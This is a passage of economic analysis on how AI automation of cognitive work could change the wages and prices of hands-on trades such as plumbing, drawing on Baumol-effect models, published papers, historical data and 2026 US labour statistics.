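The relative wage rises with cognitive output R at any finite elasticity σ. If R grows tenfold, the relative wage rises 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, tenfold at 1 and about threefold at 2. In the earlier table, the relative wage fell at an elasticity of 2 only because the cognitive workers produced and sold the extra output themselves.

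Hands-on workers' share of total income can fall even as their relative wage rises. Their income relative to the income from cognitive work is ((1 − a)/a) × (R/N)^(1/σ − 1), which grows with R only if the elasticity is below one. With equal weights and a tenfold rise in cognitive output, the hands-on share of income goes from 50 to 91 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 but falls to 24 percent at an elasticity of 2. Even in the second case, the real wage of hands-on workers doubles, because total income grows by more than enough to offset their smaller share.

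### If everyone can change jobs

This example assumes equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5, and equal numbers of cognitive and hands-on workers. Each group supplies one unit of work. Output is Y = 1/(0.5/R + 0.5/N), where R is cognitive work and N is hands-on work, so Y starts at 1. The hands-on wage is 0.5 × (Y/N)². Both groups start at a wage of 0.50, measured in units of total output.

1. AI raises cognitive output from 1 to 10, and nobody moves. Total output rises to 1.82. The hands-on wage rises to 1.65 and the cognitive wage falls to 0.02.
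2. All the cognitive workers take hands-on jobs, and AI keeps cognitive output at 10. Hands-on work doubles, total output rises to 3.33, and the hands-on wage falls from 1.65 to 1.39.
3. Now suppose that AI can supply only 1.5 times the old cognitive output, and that all the cognitive workers have moved anyway. Total output is 1.71, and the hands-on wage is 0.37.

When cognitive output is 10, crowding lowers the original hands-on workers' pay by 16 percent compared with what they would earn without it. When cognitive output is 1.5, they earn about a quarter less than before AI arrived. In this kind of model, the hands-on wage depends only on the ratio of cognitive to hands-on work, so at every elasticity it rises if cognitive output grows by a larger factor than the hands-on workforce. Here the hands-on workforce doubles, so AI has to supply at least twice the old cognitive output to keep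 the wage from falling. In an economy where 34 of every 100 workers are cognitive and all of them move, the hands-on workforce grows by 52 percent, and AI has to supply just over one and a half times the old output.

| Cognitive output compared with before | Hands-on wage if nobody moves | Hands-on wage if all cognitive workers move |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| × 2 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| × 10 | 1.65 | 1.39 |
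| × 100 | 1.96 | 1.92 |

A barrier that keeps newcomers out nearly doubles a plumber's pay when AI is only moderately productive, but raises it by about 2 percent when cognitive work is a hundred times as plentiful. How much crowding by newcomers reduces the Baumol effect therefore depends on how much AI produces, though forecasts that mention crowding usually treat it as a fixed deduction.

Hands-on pay would stay at 0.37, below its starting point, only if employers no longer hired people for cognitive work at all, perhaps because they had rebuilt their offices around AI. With 1.5 units of cognitive output and 2 of hands-on work, an hour of cognitive work would be worth 0.65, so the people who had moved to hands-on work would want to move back. If a quarter of them did, both wages would return to 0.50. Employers could stop hiring people for cognitive work for a few years, but that seems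 unlikely to last for decades while AI remains that scarce.

On the other hand, the example overstates how well hands-on workers would do, because it leaves out the equipment they have to share. In the example, twice as many plumbers do twice as much plumbing, as if each new plumber brought a van and a set of tools.

### Adding equipment: Kording and Marinescu's model

The model that Kording and Marinescu published in 2025 includes the vans and tools. Final output Y combines the output P of a physical sector with the output I of an intelligence sector, which correspond closely to hands-on and cognitive work. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital. With their baseline values, rounded, the model is

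Y = [0.2 P^(−0.67) + 0.8 I^(−0.67)]^(−1.5)

P = [0.7 K^(−0.67) + 0.3 L_P^(−0.67)]^(−1.5)

I = [m^0.45 C^0.55 + (1 − m)^0.45 L_I^0.55]^1.7

K is physical capital, such as vehicles, machines and buildings, and C is AI capital, meaning computing power and the software that makes it useful. L_P and L_I are the shares of workers in each sector, so they add up to 1. AI does a share m of cognitive tasks, and people do the rest. Workers move freely between sectors until an hour of work pays the same in both.

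Several of these numbers come from other research. The exponent −0.67 corresponds to the manufacturing elasticity of 0.6, which Kording and Marinescu use both between labour and capital in the physical sector and between the two sectors. The elasticity of 2.2 between cognitive tasks is an estimate for similar goods. Returns to scale in the intelligence sector are 0.94, as in professional services, so doubling its inputs raises its output by 92 percent. Physical capital is 1.38, and AI capital is 9, high enough that no firm would put a person on a task that AI can do. Nobody has measured the weights 0.7 and 0.2, which the paper's list of parameters describes as "set to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory".

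The model splits the effect of automation on wages into the scale and reallocation effects. When the two elasticities in the physical sector and between sectors are equal, as they are in the baseline, the split is simple:

percentage change in the wage ≈ (1/σ) × (percentage change in output − percentage change in the physical sector's share of workers).

The growth of output is the scale effect. Körding and Marinescu give the example of a restaurant where AI improves marketing and food purchasing, so each cook's work brings in more. The growth of the physical workforce is the reallocation effect. If the two elasticities differ, a third term appears for the growth of physical output. This term raises wages when cognitive and physical output substitute for each other more readily than labour and equipment do.

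The equations give the following results as automation proceeds, with both kinds of capital fixed.

| Cognitive tasks automated | Workers in the physical sector | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 43% | 2.10 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.96 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 71% | 3.49 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 93% | 4.22 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.36 | 0.70 |

As automation rises from 30 to 90 percent, output grows by 43 percent but the physical workforce grows by 55 percent, so the wage falls. It ends about a fifth below its peak but slightly above its starting point.

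Most of the early wage rise comes when the first tenth of tasks is automated. The model starts with nine units of idle AI capital and then puts them to work, which is not how AI arrives in practice. Kording and Marinescu guess, from the decline of routine office jobs, that computers had already automated about 14 percent of cognitive tasks by 2018. If so, a literal reading of the table would put almost all of the gain in the past and all of the decline in the future. They warn of a steep fall on these grounds, but the unrealistic baseline gives that warning little support.

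The outcome is also sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the sectors, the wage after full automation is 27 percent above its starting level. At 0.6 it is 7 percent above, and at about 0.9 it is 37 percent below. All three elasticities fall within what the previous section called the safer assumption for the next few years. A higher elasticity is worse for wages here because customers can more easily do without the physical output that workers have moved into producing. The chosen weights matter as much. When Kording and Marinescu raise the weight of the physical sector from 0.2 to 0.35, the hump disappears and wages rise all the way to full automation.

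### What happens when AI and equipment grow

The hump also depends on holding AI capital at 9 while AI takes over more tasks. Kording and Marinescu separate automating tasks from adding AI capital, though the two usually happen together. Automating a task displaces the workers who did it. Adding more AI to tasks it already does displaces nobody from those tasks and makes the remaining human work more valuable.

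They therefore run the model again with AI taking over all cognitive tasks within five years while AI capital keeps growing.

- If AI capital doubles every 6 months, it grows about a thousandfold in those five years. Wages rise quickly and then level off, because physical output has become the bottleneck. The baseline equations put the ceiling at about 4.8, more than seven times the starting wage.
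- If AI capital doubles every 24 months, it grows less than sixfold. Wages rise more slowly, but they do not fall.
- If AI capital doubles every 24 months and the elasticity between the sectors is 1.33, wages dip before automation is complete. Afterwards they climb slowly and without a ceiling.

The often-quoted fall in wages appears in the baseline, where the amount of AI is fixed. When AI grows, at either speed, wages fall only if cognitive and physical output are substitutes. The runs with growing AI seem more realistic, given how fast AI capacity has been growing.

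Physical capital stays fixed in all three. Körding and Marinescu also run a version of the baseline with twice as much capital, which raises the wage throughout. By their equations, the wage after full automation is then 0.94 instead of 0.70. They expect investment to rise, since equipment earns more when there are more people to use it. A fixed stock is still a fair approximation if automation takes five years, but a poor one if it takes two decades. Capital in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, which amounts to 18 percent over five years and a doubling in about 21. Some of the delay is building time, as manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average, according to Körding and Marinescu.

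The model's greater limitation for forecasting plumbers' pay is that it has a single wage. All workers in it are alike and change sector at no cost, so a plumber and an analyst always earn the same. The model can be used to study whether crowding might lower pay in general, but not how plumbers' pay would change relative to other workers' pay.

In the baseline, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in cognitive jobs falls, so a decline in that share is a useful warning sign. Kording and Marinescu cite research by Hampole and colleagues in which AI reduces demand for exposed jobs but firms that use AI grow faster, so the share of workers in some physical occupations, such as food preparation, declines slightly. As long as that continues, workers are not crowding into physical jobs on a scale that could lower pay.

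### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024) let capital respond in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank all human tasks by how much computing a machine would need to perform them. Capital can do every task below a threshold, which rises as computers improve. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

Labour earns more than an equal amount of capital as long as capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61 percent of tasks automated. If capital never grew, labour would lose this advantage at 82 percent automation, when the wage, by their equations, would be 0.50, down from 1.40 at the start. At that point there are so many workers for the remaining tasks that some go back to competing with machines. With capital fixed, the wage would peak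 at 58 percent automation, so this economy starts just past the peak and relies on new investment to keep wages from falling.

Whether investment keeps up depends on the pace of automation. If AI automates every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. If automation takes 5 years, wages collapse after about three. If AI automates 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and the hard ones never run out, wages keep growing much as they have over the past century.

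Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario is the closest to the forecast about plumbers. AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years, for instance by automating cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because the available capital cannot employ everyone productively. Investment then catches up, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages start to rise. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, wages instead rise first and fall later. Both results come from workers crowding onto a limited stock of capital, but the models differ in how fast workers are displaced and whether investment adds equipment.

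In a footnote to the March 2024 version of their paper, Korinek and Suh announce an extension with separate cognitive and physical tasks, but the extensions that follow do not include one. The nearest is a version in which workers differ in the complexity of the tasks they can perform. Once machines can do everything a worker can, that worker earns only what a machine earns, while workers who can do harder tasks earn more and more. A plumber could count as highly skilled in this sense, since moving a body through a cluttered house takes a great deal of computing. However, nobody in this version can learn a harder task, so displaced analysts never become plumbers, and the gap in pay has no limit. Kording and Marinescu assume the opposite extreme, in which workers move freely between kinds of work. Korinek and Suh doubt that manual work will stay protected for long, given progress in robotics.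 A later section covers the effect of robotics on wages.

Another extension shows when wages fall and rise by treating computing as a special kind of capital that takes time to build. When a batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, there is not enough computing to do them all, so people and machines work side by side. Wages fall as computing capacity grows, until machines have replaced the last person in those tasks. Further computing then makes the remaining human work more valuable, and wages rise. Pay is therefore lowest around the time machines finish replacing people in those tasks, much as in the case of 1.5 units of cognitive output above.

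### What keeps displaced workers out of the trades

Real workers fall somewhere between the two extremes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030 with two groups of workers and a separate wage for each. The cognitive group includes management, professional, sales and office workers, who make up 62.4 percent of the workforce, and the other group includes everyone else. This split doesn't exactly match the one between cognitive and hands-on work, because teachers, doctors and nurses count as cognitive.

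AI lowers the demand for cognitive workers, but their relative wage falls slowly, and about half of any gap remains after a year. Employers want fewer workers at that wage, so they lay some off. The unemployed search for work in both groups, but searching outside their own group is much less effective. In normal times it is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. At that value, one in seven people who find a job changes group, as in US survey data. Each month, employers in the other group advertise only some of the jobs they want to fill.

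In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues cut the effectiveness of searching for jobs across groups to 4 percent. Compared with what it would have been without AI, cognitive pay ends up 11.5 percent lower and pay in the other group 34 percent higher, so the other group's relative wage is about 51 percent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

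Under the model's equations, if everyone could change jobs freely, about 15 of every 100 workers would move into the other group, and the common wage would be about 7 percent above the path without AI. Most of the 34 percent gain in this scenario therefore arises because others cannot join that group, and it shrinks as they do. In the long run, the model returns to a single wage. In the mildest of the three scenarios, the two groups' pay hardly diverges. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

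The 4 percent is an assumption that covers every obstacle at once. The obstacles work differently, though, and some last much longer than others.

A licensing requirement keeps people out of a trade only while it remains law. If repairs become very expensive, customers will press for looser rules and licence holders for tighter ones, so predicting the requirement's effect on pay partly means predicting politics. An apprenticeship takes time even if everyone wants more plumbers. Suppose a trade has 100 qualified workers, loses 3 a year to retirement and takes on 3 apprentices a year, who each train for four years. If it doubles its intake, the number of qualified workers stays the same for four years and then grows by 3 a year, so it takes 14 years to grow by 30 percent. Tripling the intake would shorten this to 9 years, but qualified workers have to supervise the apprentices, and that is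 hands-on work too. Apprentices do useful work before they qualify, so the true delay is somewhat shorter.

Age affects whether retraining is worthwhile because workers need enough years afterwards to recover its cost. Suppose a displaced analyst could earn $40,000 a year in a warehouse, or $30,000 as an apprentice for four years and $60,000 afterwards. The apprenticeship costs $40,000 in lost pay, which the analyst recovers two years after qualifying. This is an easy choice at 35, but someone who starts at 60 breaks even at 66, when the work may be too hard on their knees. Limited strength or poor health excludes some people at any age, although lifting equipment can make some jobs less demanding.

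Cognitive workers may not be used to location limiting which jobs they can take. An analyst can work for an employer in another city, but a roofer has to live near the work. Displaced workers in a city with many offices will compete for the same local jobs, while a town with few offices may have little competition for those jobs and high repair prices. A national average wage would not show these local differences.

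Because of these barriers, crowding will probably not spread evenly across hands-on work. Newcomers take jobs they can start quickly, such as delivery, cleaning or warehouse work. In the economy with 66 hands-on workers out of 100, suppose 16 of them are in protected trades and 50 are in open jobs. If 17 displaced cognitive workers arrive and all take open jobs, the workforce there grows by 34 percent, compared with 26 percent if they had spread out evenly, and the protected trades don't grow at all. A forecast that is right about the average hands-on wage can then be too low for plumbers and too high for cleaners.

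Korinek and colleagues probably understate what newcomers lose, because in their model a worker who changes group earns the new group's full wage at once, with no deduction for lost experience. A former software developer in the first year of an electrical apprenticeship earns much less than an electrician and gets less done. The lower pay makes the move less attractive, and because newcomers get less done, a headcount overstates how much they add to the labor supply.

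Some displaced workers will find new cognitive jobs, so they won't compete with plumbers and others for hands-on work. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) describes how IKEA introduced a chatbot in 2021 that within two years was resolving about 47 percent of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, a cognitive job that brought in about €1.3 billion. In the mildest scenario from Korinek and colleagues, one new cognitive task appears for every two that AI automates, but in their extreme scenario none appear.

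Wong draws the line between protected and exposed work differently. He argues that AI cannot acquire first-personal skill, his term for skill that people get from being in a situation themselves. One example is a teacher noticing that a pupil has stopped listening. As AI gets cheaper, a Baumol effect raises the pay for this skill. That pay eventually overtakes the pay for ordinary cognitive skill if the tasks that only people can do rely heavily enough on first-personal skill. Work that uses this skill only partly overlaps with hands-on work, since a design consultant on a video call may have plenty of it. If the argument is right, experience is itself a barrier to entry that no change in licensing rules can remove. The argument depends on the claim that no body of data will ever contain such experience, which is a strong assumption about future AI systems.

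### When the customers lose their income

Displaced workers also buy manual services, so who receives their lost income affects demand for those services. The CES function leaves this out because it effectively assumes that a dollar of income buys the same mix of things whoever receives it. If an analyst's salary becomes profit for the owner of an AI system, and the owner spends less of it on plumbers than the analyst did, demand for plumbers falls even though the economy as a whole is richer.

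In a hypothetical town of 100 households, 34 live on a cognitive worker's wage of $100,000 and the other 66 earn $60,000 each. All of them spend 5 percent of their income on repairs and renovation, so the local trades take in $368,000 a year. If 17 of the cognitive workers lose their jobs and find others that pay $40,000, their households each spend $3,000 less on this work, and the trades lose $51,000, or 14 percent of their revenue. The lost wages total about $1 million. If the owners of the AI systems receive that money and spend 1 percent of it on the town's trades, the trades recover about $10,000 and are still down 11 percent.

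The national figures are less alarming than the town's. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI, but labour's share of it falls from 60 to 45 percent, so workers as a whole receive about 1 percent less than they would have without AI. Spending power moves from cognitive workers to hands-on workers, who also buy manual services such as roof repairs. The income of capital owners rises by about 80 percent, and which trades gain depends on how they use it. Investment in data centres and power lines employs electricians and builders but does little for hairdressers.

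That calculation assumes an orderly adjustment. Korinek and colleagues note that their model cannot produce a slump in which layoffs reduce spending and lower spending causes more layoffs. With one in five cognitive workers unemployed, such a slump would be a serious possibility. Central banks and governments could partly counter it. The section on inequality returns to taxes and transfers.

When office workers lose their jobs, some trades lose more business than others. A household will pay for a burst pipe out of savings if it must, but it can postpone a new bathroom for years. People without work also have less money and more time, so they are more likely to paint the kitchen themselves, perhaps with instructions from an AI system. A firm that mostly does emergency repairs would lose much less business than one that fits kitchens for office workers.

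A household cuts its spending within weeks of losing a salary, while training a new plumber takes years and building a new factory takes about two years. In a place with many office workers, the first effect of AI on the trades could therefore be fewer orders for renovation, well before any displaced worker starts working in a trade.

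## What earlier uneven automation did to service prices and wages

Productivity grew at very different rates across industries long before AI, so economists can check the method against decades of data. Its predictions about prices fit the data well. Pay is harder to predict, as the very different earnings of doctors and barbers show.

### Prices across industries

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) tested Baumol's predictions on US industry data from 1948 to 2001. Industries with stagnant technology clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative real output. Pay differed much less across industries than prices did. Where productivity grew fast, most of the gain went to customers as lower prices, and little went to the industry's workers. Baumol's model predicts this when workers can change industry.

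Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, ran a similar test on prices in 139 industries, including many services, from 1987 to 2016. They used multifactor productivity growth, which is the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour, capital, energy, materials and purchased services. Prices rose most in the industries where productivity grew least. They then sorted the industries into 16 groups by productivity growth and by the share of workers with a college education. Prices rose most in the group with the lowest productivity growth and the highest share of graduates. Industries with fast productivity growth had small price increases even if they employed many graduates.

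Cars show the same pattern within a single market. Between 1950 and 2016 the price of a new car in the United States halved after inflation, while the price of maintaining one rose by 75 percent. Maintenance therefore became about three and a half times as expensive relative to the car. The cost of building homes, which also takes a lot of manual work, rose by only about 40 percent.

Helland and Tabarrok's figures also allow a rough check of the formula from the first section, in which the relative price of a service equals its relative wage multiplied by the productivity of goods relative to the service. College prices rose 5.9-fold after inflation and consumer goods prices fell 47 percent, so college became about 11 times as expensive relative to goods. Between 1950 and 2010, manufacturing productivity grew sixfold relative to productivity in health, education and government services, which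 by itself accounts for a sixfold rise in the relative price. The remaining factor of 1.8 must come from labour costs that rose faster in colleges than in factories, or from something outside the model.

Imports may explain part of the gap between goods and service prices. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Tabarrok rejoinder*, notes that Americans imported few cars and shoes in 1950 but many later, whereas car repair and shoe repair never faced foreign competition. Imports make goods cheaper without making American workers more productive. If domestic productivity had caused the whole fall in goods prices, he argues, American incomes would be much higher than they are. Trade can't easily explain why prices track productivity across so many industries, but it probably makes the gap larger than the Baumol effect alone would.

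### Education and health care

American schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, both in 2015 dollars. Helland and Tabarrok attribute most of the increase to higher spending per teacher and more teachers per pupil. Instructional spending per teacher, 90 percent of which is pay and benefits, rose 2.6-fold over the period. They think it reasonable that other costs, such as administration, rose in proportion. They find little support for the common view that the increase comes from waste, especially surplus administrators and, at universities, climbing walls. Administration's share of spending at public universities stayed close to 16 percent from 1980 to 2014, and the share spent on buildings and equipment fell.

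Health care followed a similar course. Real spending per person rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2016. Doctors' and nurses' real incomes tripled, and the number of each per person more than doubled.

Families and governments bought more teaching and medicine as prices rose, which makes sense if productivity growth elsewhere was also making them richer. If waste or stricter rules had simply made these services more expensive, people should have bought less of them. This is what happened with subways in New York, which cost 2 to 10 times as much to build as in other rich countries, so the city relies on old ones.

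Rising incomes might explain health spending without any Baumol effect, since richer people may want to spend a larger share of their money on living longer. Helland and Tabarrok cite a test of this idea by Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, who studied American regions that oil price booms had made richer. Health spending there grew by a smaller percentage than income. Rising incomes also would not explain why health care prices, as opposed to the quantity of care people buy, keep rising in the long run.

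Critics have mostly accepted these figures but disputed the cause. Helland and Tabarrok had used a count of the federal rules that apply to each industry and found little relation between regulation and price increases. To test market power, they had looked at the four largest firms' share of each industry's sales. They found a weak relation, which disappeared when they left out the tobacco industry and the petroleum and coal products industry.

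The economist Bryan Caplan replied that a rule can raise prices over time without becoming any stricter. If the government admits only a fixed number of foreign doctors, for example, fees rise as demand for medicine grows. In Bet On It's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, he doubts that the Baumol effect explains even half of the rise in education and health prices, and he puts much of the blame on government spending. In a later exchange on Bet On It, he proposed testing whether prices rose most where government funding grew most, with more weight on larger industries. Tabarrok answered that regulation probably does raise prices but does not explain why they rose more in some industries than in others. Caplan's test would not settle much, because education and health care, the two industries in dispute, are so large that they would dominate the result.

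Cosmetic surgery is harder for Helland and Tabarrok to explain. Surgeons are highly skilled and do hands-on work, but patients usually pay for cosmetic procedures themselves. An Econlib article reports that the price of plastic surgery rose by 32 percent over a period in which consumer prices rose by 47 percent. If expensive skilled labour alone were enough to raise a service's relative price, plastic surgery should have risen in price faster than inflation. Better techniques may explain part of the difference, and cosmetic surgery is only one branch of medicine, but the case suggests that insurance and public funding substantially affect prices in the other branches.

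Another objection is that Baumol's model has a single wage, while actual incomes grew at different rates. Between 1960 and 2016, doctors' real incomes tripled, the average American income rose by about 50 percent, and the incomes of barbers and bus drivers hardly rose. Kling observes in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered* that Tabarrok has to add a growing premium for skill to make the theory fit. He argues that this premium depends partly on rules that protect workers with credentials, and that subsidies for education and health care increase it.

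This objection matters for forecasts of plumbers' pay. A haircut, like a string quartet performance, takes about as much labour as it ever did, so a simple version of the theory predicts that barbers' pay would have kept up with the average. It fell behind by about a third, probably because barbers could not become doctors or engineers, and the jobs they could have taken were not paying much more either. Kling quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that factory workers are not getting paid more, so few barbers could have raised their pay much by moving to a factory. Licensing didn't help barbers much, though Caplan mentions that every state requires it. Becoming a doctor takes far longer, and demand for doctors grew fast enough to raise their pay even as the number of doctors per person doubled.

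### When the slow sector gains workers

A service can become more expensive while its workforce either grows or shrinks. Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, worked out the condition that decides which happens. The sectors in their model use the same technology except that productivity grows faster in some than in others, and workers and capital move freely. For any two sectors that make only consumer products,

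growth of employment in the slow sector relative to the fast one = (1 − ε) × (productivity growth in the fast sector − productivity growth in the slow one).

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between the products in consumers' spending. Workers move into the slow sector if ε is below one and out of it if ε is above one. In either case, the relative price of the slow sector's product rises by the productivity gap.

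Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in software and 1 percent in home repair, and the elasticity is 0.5. Each year, repairs become 2 percent more expensive relative to software, and customers buy about 1 percent fewer of them relative to software. But repair firms' productivity also falls 2 percent further behind, so they need about 1 percent more workers relative to software firms. After 35 years, the relative price of a repair has doubled, relative employment in repair is up by about 40 percent, and the relative quantity of repairs is down by about 30 percent. If the elasticity were 2, relative employment in repair would have halved.

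Ngai and Pissarides cite international consumption data as support for an elasticity below one. Over time, the shares of spending on different products change much more than the real quantities, as one would expect if people mostly keep buying a service when its price rises.

In Ngai and Pissarides's model, everyone who produces for consumers eventually works in the sector with the slowest productivity growth. Baumol had concluded that economic growth would then approach zero. Ngai and Pissarides include capital, which Baumol had left out, and find that total output can keep growing at a steady rate. However, they measure output in units of manufactured goods. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) note that the slowdown reappears in such models if one measures growth the way statistical agencies do.

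Duernecker and colleagues also measured how much the shift towards industries with slow productivity growth has reduced productivity growth in the United States as a whole. They used data on 63 industries and adjusted hours of work for differences in skill. If the industries had kept their early post-war shares of the economy, multifactor productivity would have grown by 0.81 percent a year from 1949 to 2019 instead of 0.57 percent, and would have been 18 percent higher by the end of the period. The annual loss peaked at 0.48 percentage points in the 1980s and was 0.13 in the 2010s. Nordhaus's estimates of the annual loss for 1948 to 2001 range from 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points, depending on the method.

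To see whether it would grow again, Duernecker and colleagues divided services into a progressive group, where output per unit of labour had grown by 2.35 percent a year since 1947, and a stagnant group, where it had grown by 0.33 percent. Until the 1970s, the stagnant group's share of service output, measured in dollars, rose along with its relative price. Then the relative price began to rise faster, and the share levelled off. They infer that customers switch fairly readily between the two groups, with an elasticity of substitution above one, even though goods and services as a whole are complements. Rising incomes have the opposite effect, because households spend a larger share on stagnant services as they get richer, as a survey of American households between 1999 and 2015 also shows.

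If they are right, services with almost no productivity growth cannot come to dominate the economy, because they eventually become so expensive that customers leave. However, the stagnant group's share of service employment has kept rising, so a limit is less evident in employment than in spending. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the loss of productivity growth to shrink rapidly in the United States but not in Europe, where some stagnant services have expanded a great deal.

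An elasticity above one between fast and slow services would ease worries about bottlenecks in an economy with AI, but it doesn't measure how readily cognitive work replaces hands-on work. Much of the work that AI now does cheaply was in the slow, or stagnant, group, which includes legal services, data processing and computer systems design. The fast, or progressive, group includes trucking, warehousing and waste management. Construction, which employs many plumbers and electricians, counts as a goods industry and is in neither group.

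### Computers and low-paid service jobs

The closest precedent for crowding came when computers took over routine work, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, compared local US labour markets. Places that started with more routine jobs adopted computers faster, and more of their workers without a college education ended up in low-paid services such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care. Pay in those services rose even though people were moving into them.

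Autor and Dorn attribute this to goods being poor substitutes for services. Computers made many products cheaper, but a cheaper television can't replace office cleaning or childcare, so demand for this work rose, as did the number of people doing it. The previous section's model with two kinds of work gives the same result when automated output grows by a larger factor than the hands-on workforce.

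Rising service pay often failed to make up for what workers lost when they had to move into services. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, note that the new service jobs paid less than the production jobs they replaced, many of which had been unionised. A machine operator who became a cleaner could take a large pay cut even in a decade when cleaners' pay was rising. The long-run gains for existing service workers also look small. Bus drivers and barbers had about the same real income in 2016 as in 1960, so any gains they made in the computer era only offset losses at other times.

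Deming and colleagues used census and survey data to trace American occupations from 1880 to 2024. They found that low-paid service employment grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s, then stalled in the early 2010s. By 2024, every major group of these occupations except health support had a similar share of employment to 20 years earlier. From 2016 to 2022, the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about two percentage points, while the share of high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than four.

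Deming and colleagues think service jobs declined mainly because pay rose at the bottom of the labour market, where employers were struggling to find workers. In the 1990s and 2000s, service work had expanded as displaced workers moved into it. Later it became more expensive, and employers hired fewer people to do it. Low-paid workers' earnings rose in both periods, so someone looking for a Baumol effect on pay could easily confuse the two. Employment is the better guide to whether displaced workers are moving into service work, because it rose in the first period and fell in the second.

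Retail is a more recent example. Online shops use predictive software, an early form of AI, to recommend products and decide what to keep in stock. Between 2013 and 2023 the United States lost 850,000 retail sales jobs while adding more than 19 million jobs overall. Productivity growth in retail reached 4 to 5 percent a year. Jobs for delivery drivers, stockers and people who fill orders grew over the same period. These jobs are easy to enter and require little training, and drivers and stockers did not become scarce in the way doctors did.

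### How far the precedents apply to AI

The price finding is the safest of these to apply to AI. It depends only on a persistent gap in productivity growth between sectors, and it has held through oil shocks, several waves of new technology and large changes in how governments pay for services.

AI may require workers to change occupations much faster than earlier automation did. Agriculture's share of American employment fell by about four percentage points a decade between 1880 and 1970. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, about 15 of every 100 workers would have to move out of the cognitive group by 2030 to equalise pay. At the agricultural rate, that would take almost 40 years. A change that slow can happen largely as older workers retire and young people choose other occupations. With only a few years to adjust, people have to change occupation in mid-career, so the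 barriers to entering a trade matter much more.

Deming and colleagues expect AI to disrupt work over many decades, as earlier technologies did. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting 20 years later, and factories had electrified only half of their capacity by the early 1920s. This precedent is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because an office can start using an AI system on the computers it already has, whereas a factory built around a steam engine's driveshaft had to be rearranged before it could make good use of electricity. Reorganising the office around AI may still take years.

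AI is also likely to displace different workers than computers did. Computers mainly displaced workers without degrees, who moved into jobs that required little training. AI threatens many people with degrees and good pay. More of them could qualify as nurses or electricians, so the crowding might eventually reach trades that the earlier wave didn't affect. These people are also important customers for manual services. Professional occupations, including managers, teachers and doctors, kept growing through the computer era and made up about 45 percent of American jobs in 2024. The growing incomes of people in these occupations helped pay for restaurant meals and child care. If AI reduces those incomes, hands-on workers will lose a source of demand that their predecessors had.

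But the most important difference is probably what happens to pay in the automated sector. In Helland and Tabarrok's account, schools and hospitals had to pay more because skilled people were becoming more valuable elsewhere. An AI system that replaces skilled people works more like the imports in Kling's objection, because it makes their product cheaper without raising their income or bargaining power. Helland and Tabarrok argue that training more programmers and engineers would lower the price of medical care, because these professions draw on the same supply of skill as medicine. AI that does a programmer's work should have a similar effect.

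Teachers' pay and benefits make up a little under half of what American schools spend. If AI lowers the pay of graduates in office jobs by 20 percent, and teachers' pay eventually falls by the same proportion, the cost per pupil falls by about 10 percent, although each teacher still teaches the same number of children. If the price of an office report falls by 95 percent over the same period, a year of schooling becomes 18 times as expensive relative to reports, even though teachers earn less.

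## Reading wages and prices in the trades in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, electricians in the United States were getting large raises while employers in office industries hired few beginners. So far, data centre construction explains the figures better than a general scarcity of hands-on work does, even though they look like the start of a Baumol effect from AI. Most of the gain in relative pay has gone to construction workers, while the pay of carers, whom the AI industry does not need, has fallen relative to that of office workers.

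### What a Baumol effect would look like

If AI is making cognitive work cheap and hands-on work relatively scarce, four changes should appear in official statistics:

- Pay for hands-on work rises faster than pay for cognitive work.
- Repairs, care and haircuts become more expensive relative to goods.
- People who would have taken office jobs train for hands-on ones.
- Hairdressers and carers share in the gains, along with the trades that AI companies hire.

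Hairdressers and carers are the most useful check for a Baumol effect, because a building boom alone could raise electricians' pay and attract apprentices. Baumol's original model also doesn't predict a rise in manual workers' relative pay, because it assumes equal wages in sectors with fast and slow productivity growth.

### Pay and jobs by industry

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies each month on how many people they employ and what they pay. The table compares average hourly earnings and job counts in October 2026 with those a year earlier, using figures from the bureau's release *The Employment Situation* (2026).

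| Industry | Hourly pay, October 2026 | Change in pay | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $42.03 | +4.7% | +1.5% |
| Information | $55.70 | +4.6% | −4.2% |
| Leisure and hospitality | $23.90 | +3.9% | +0.1% |
| Financial activities | $49.74 | +3.2% | −1.1% |
| Professional and business services | $46.25 | +3.0% | +1.2% |
| Other services | $34.43 | +2.9% | +0.8% |
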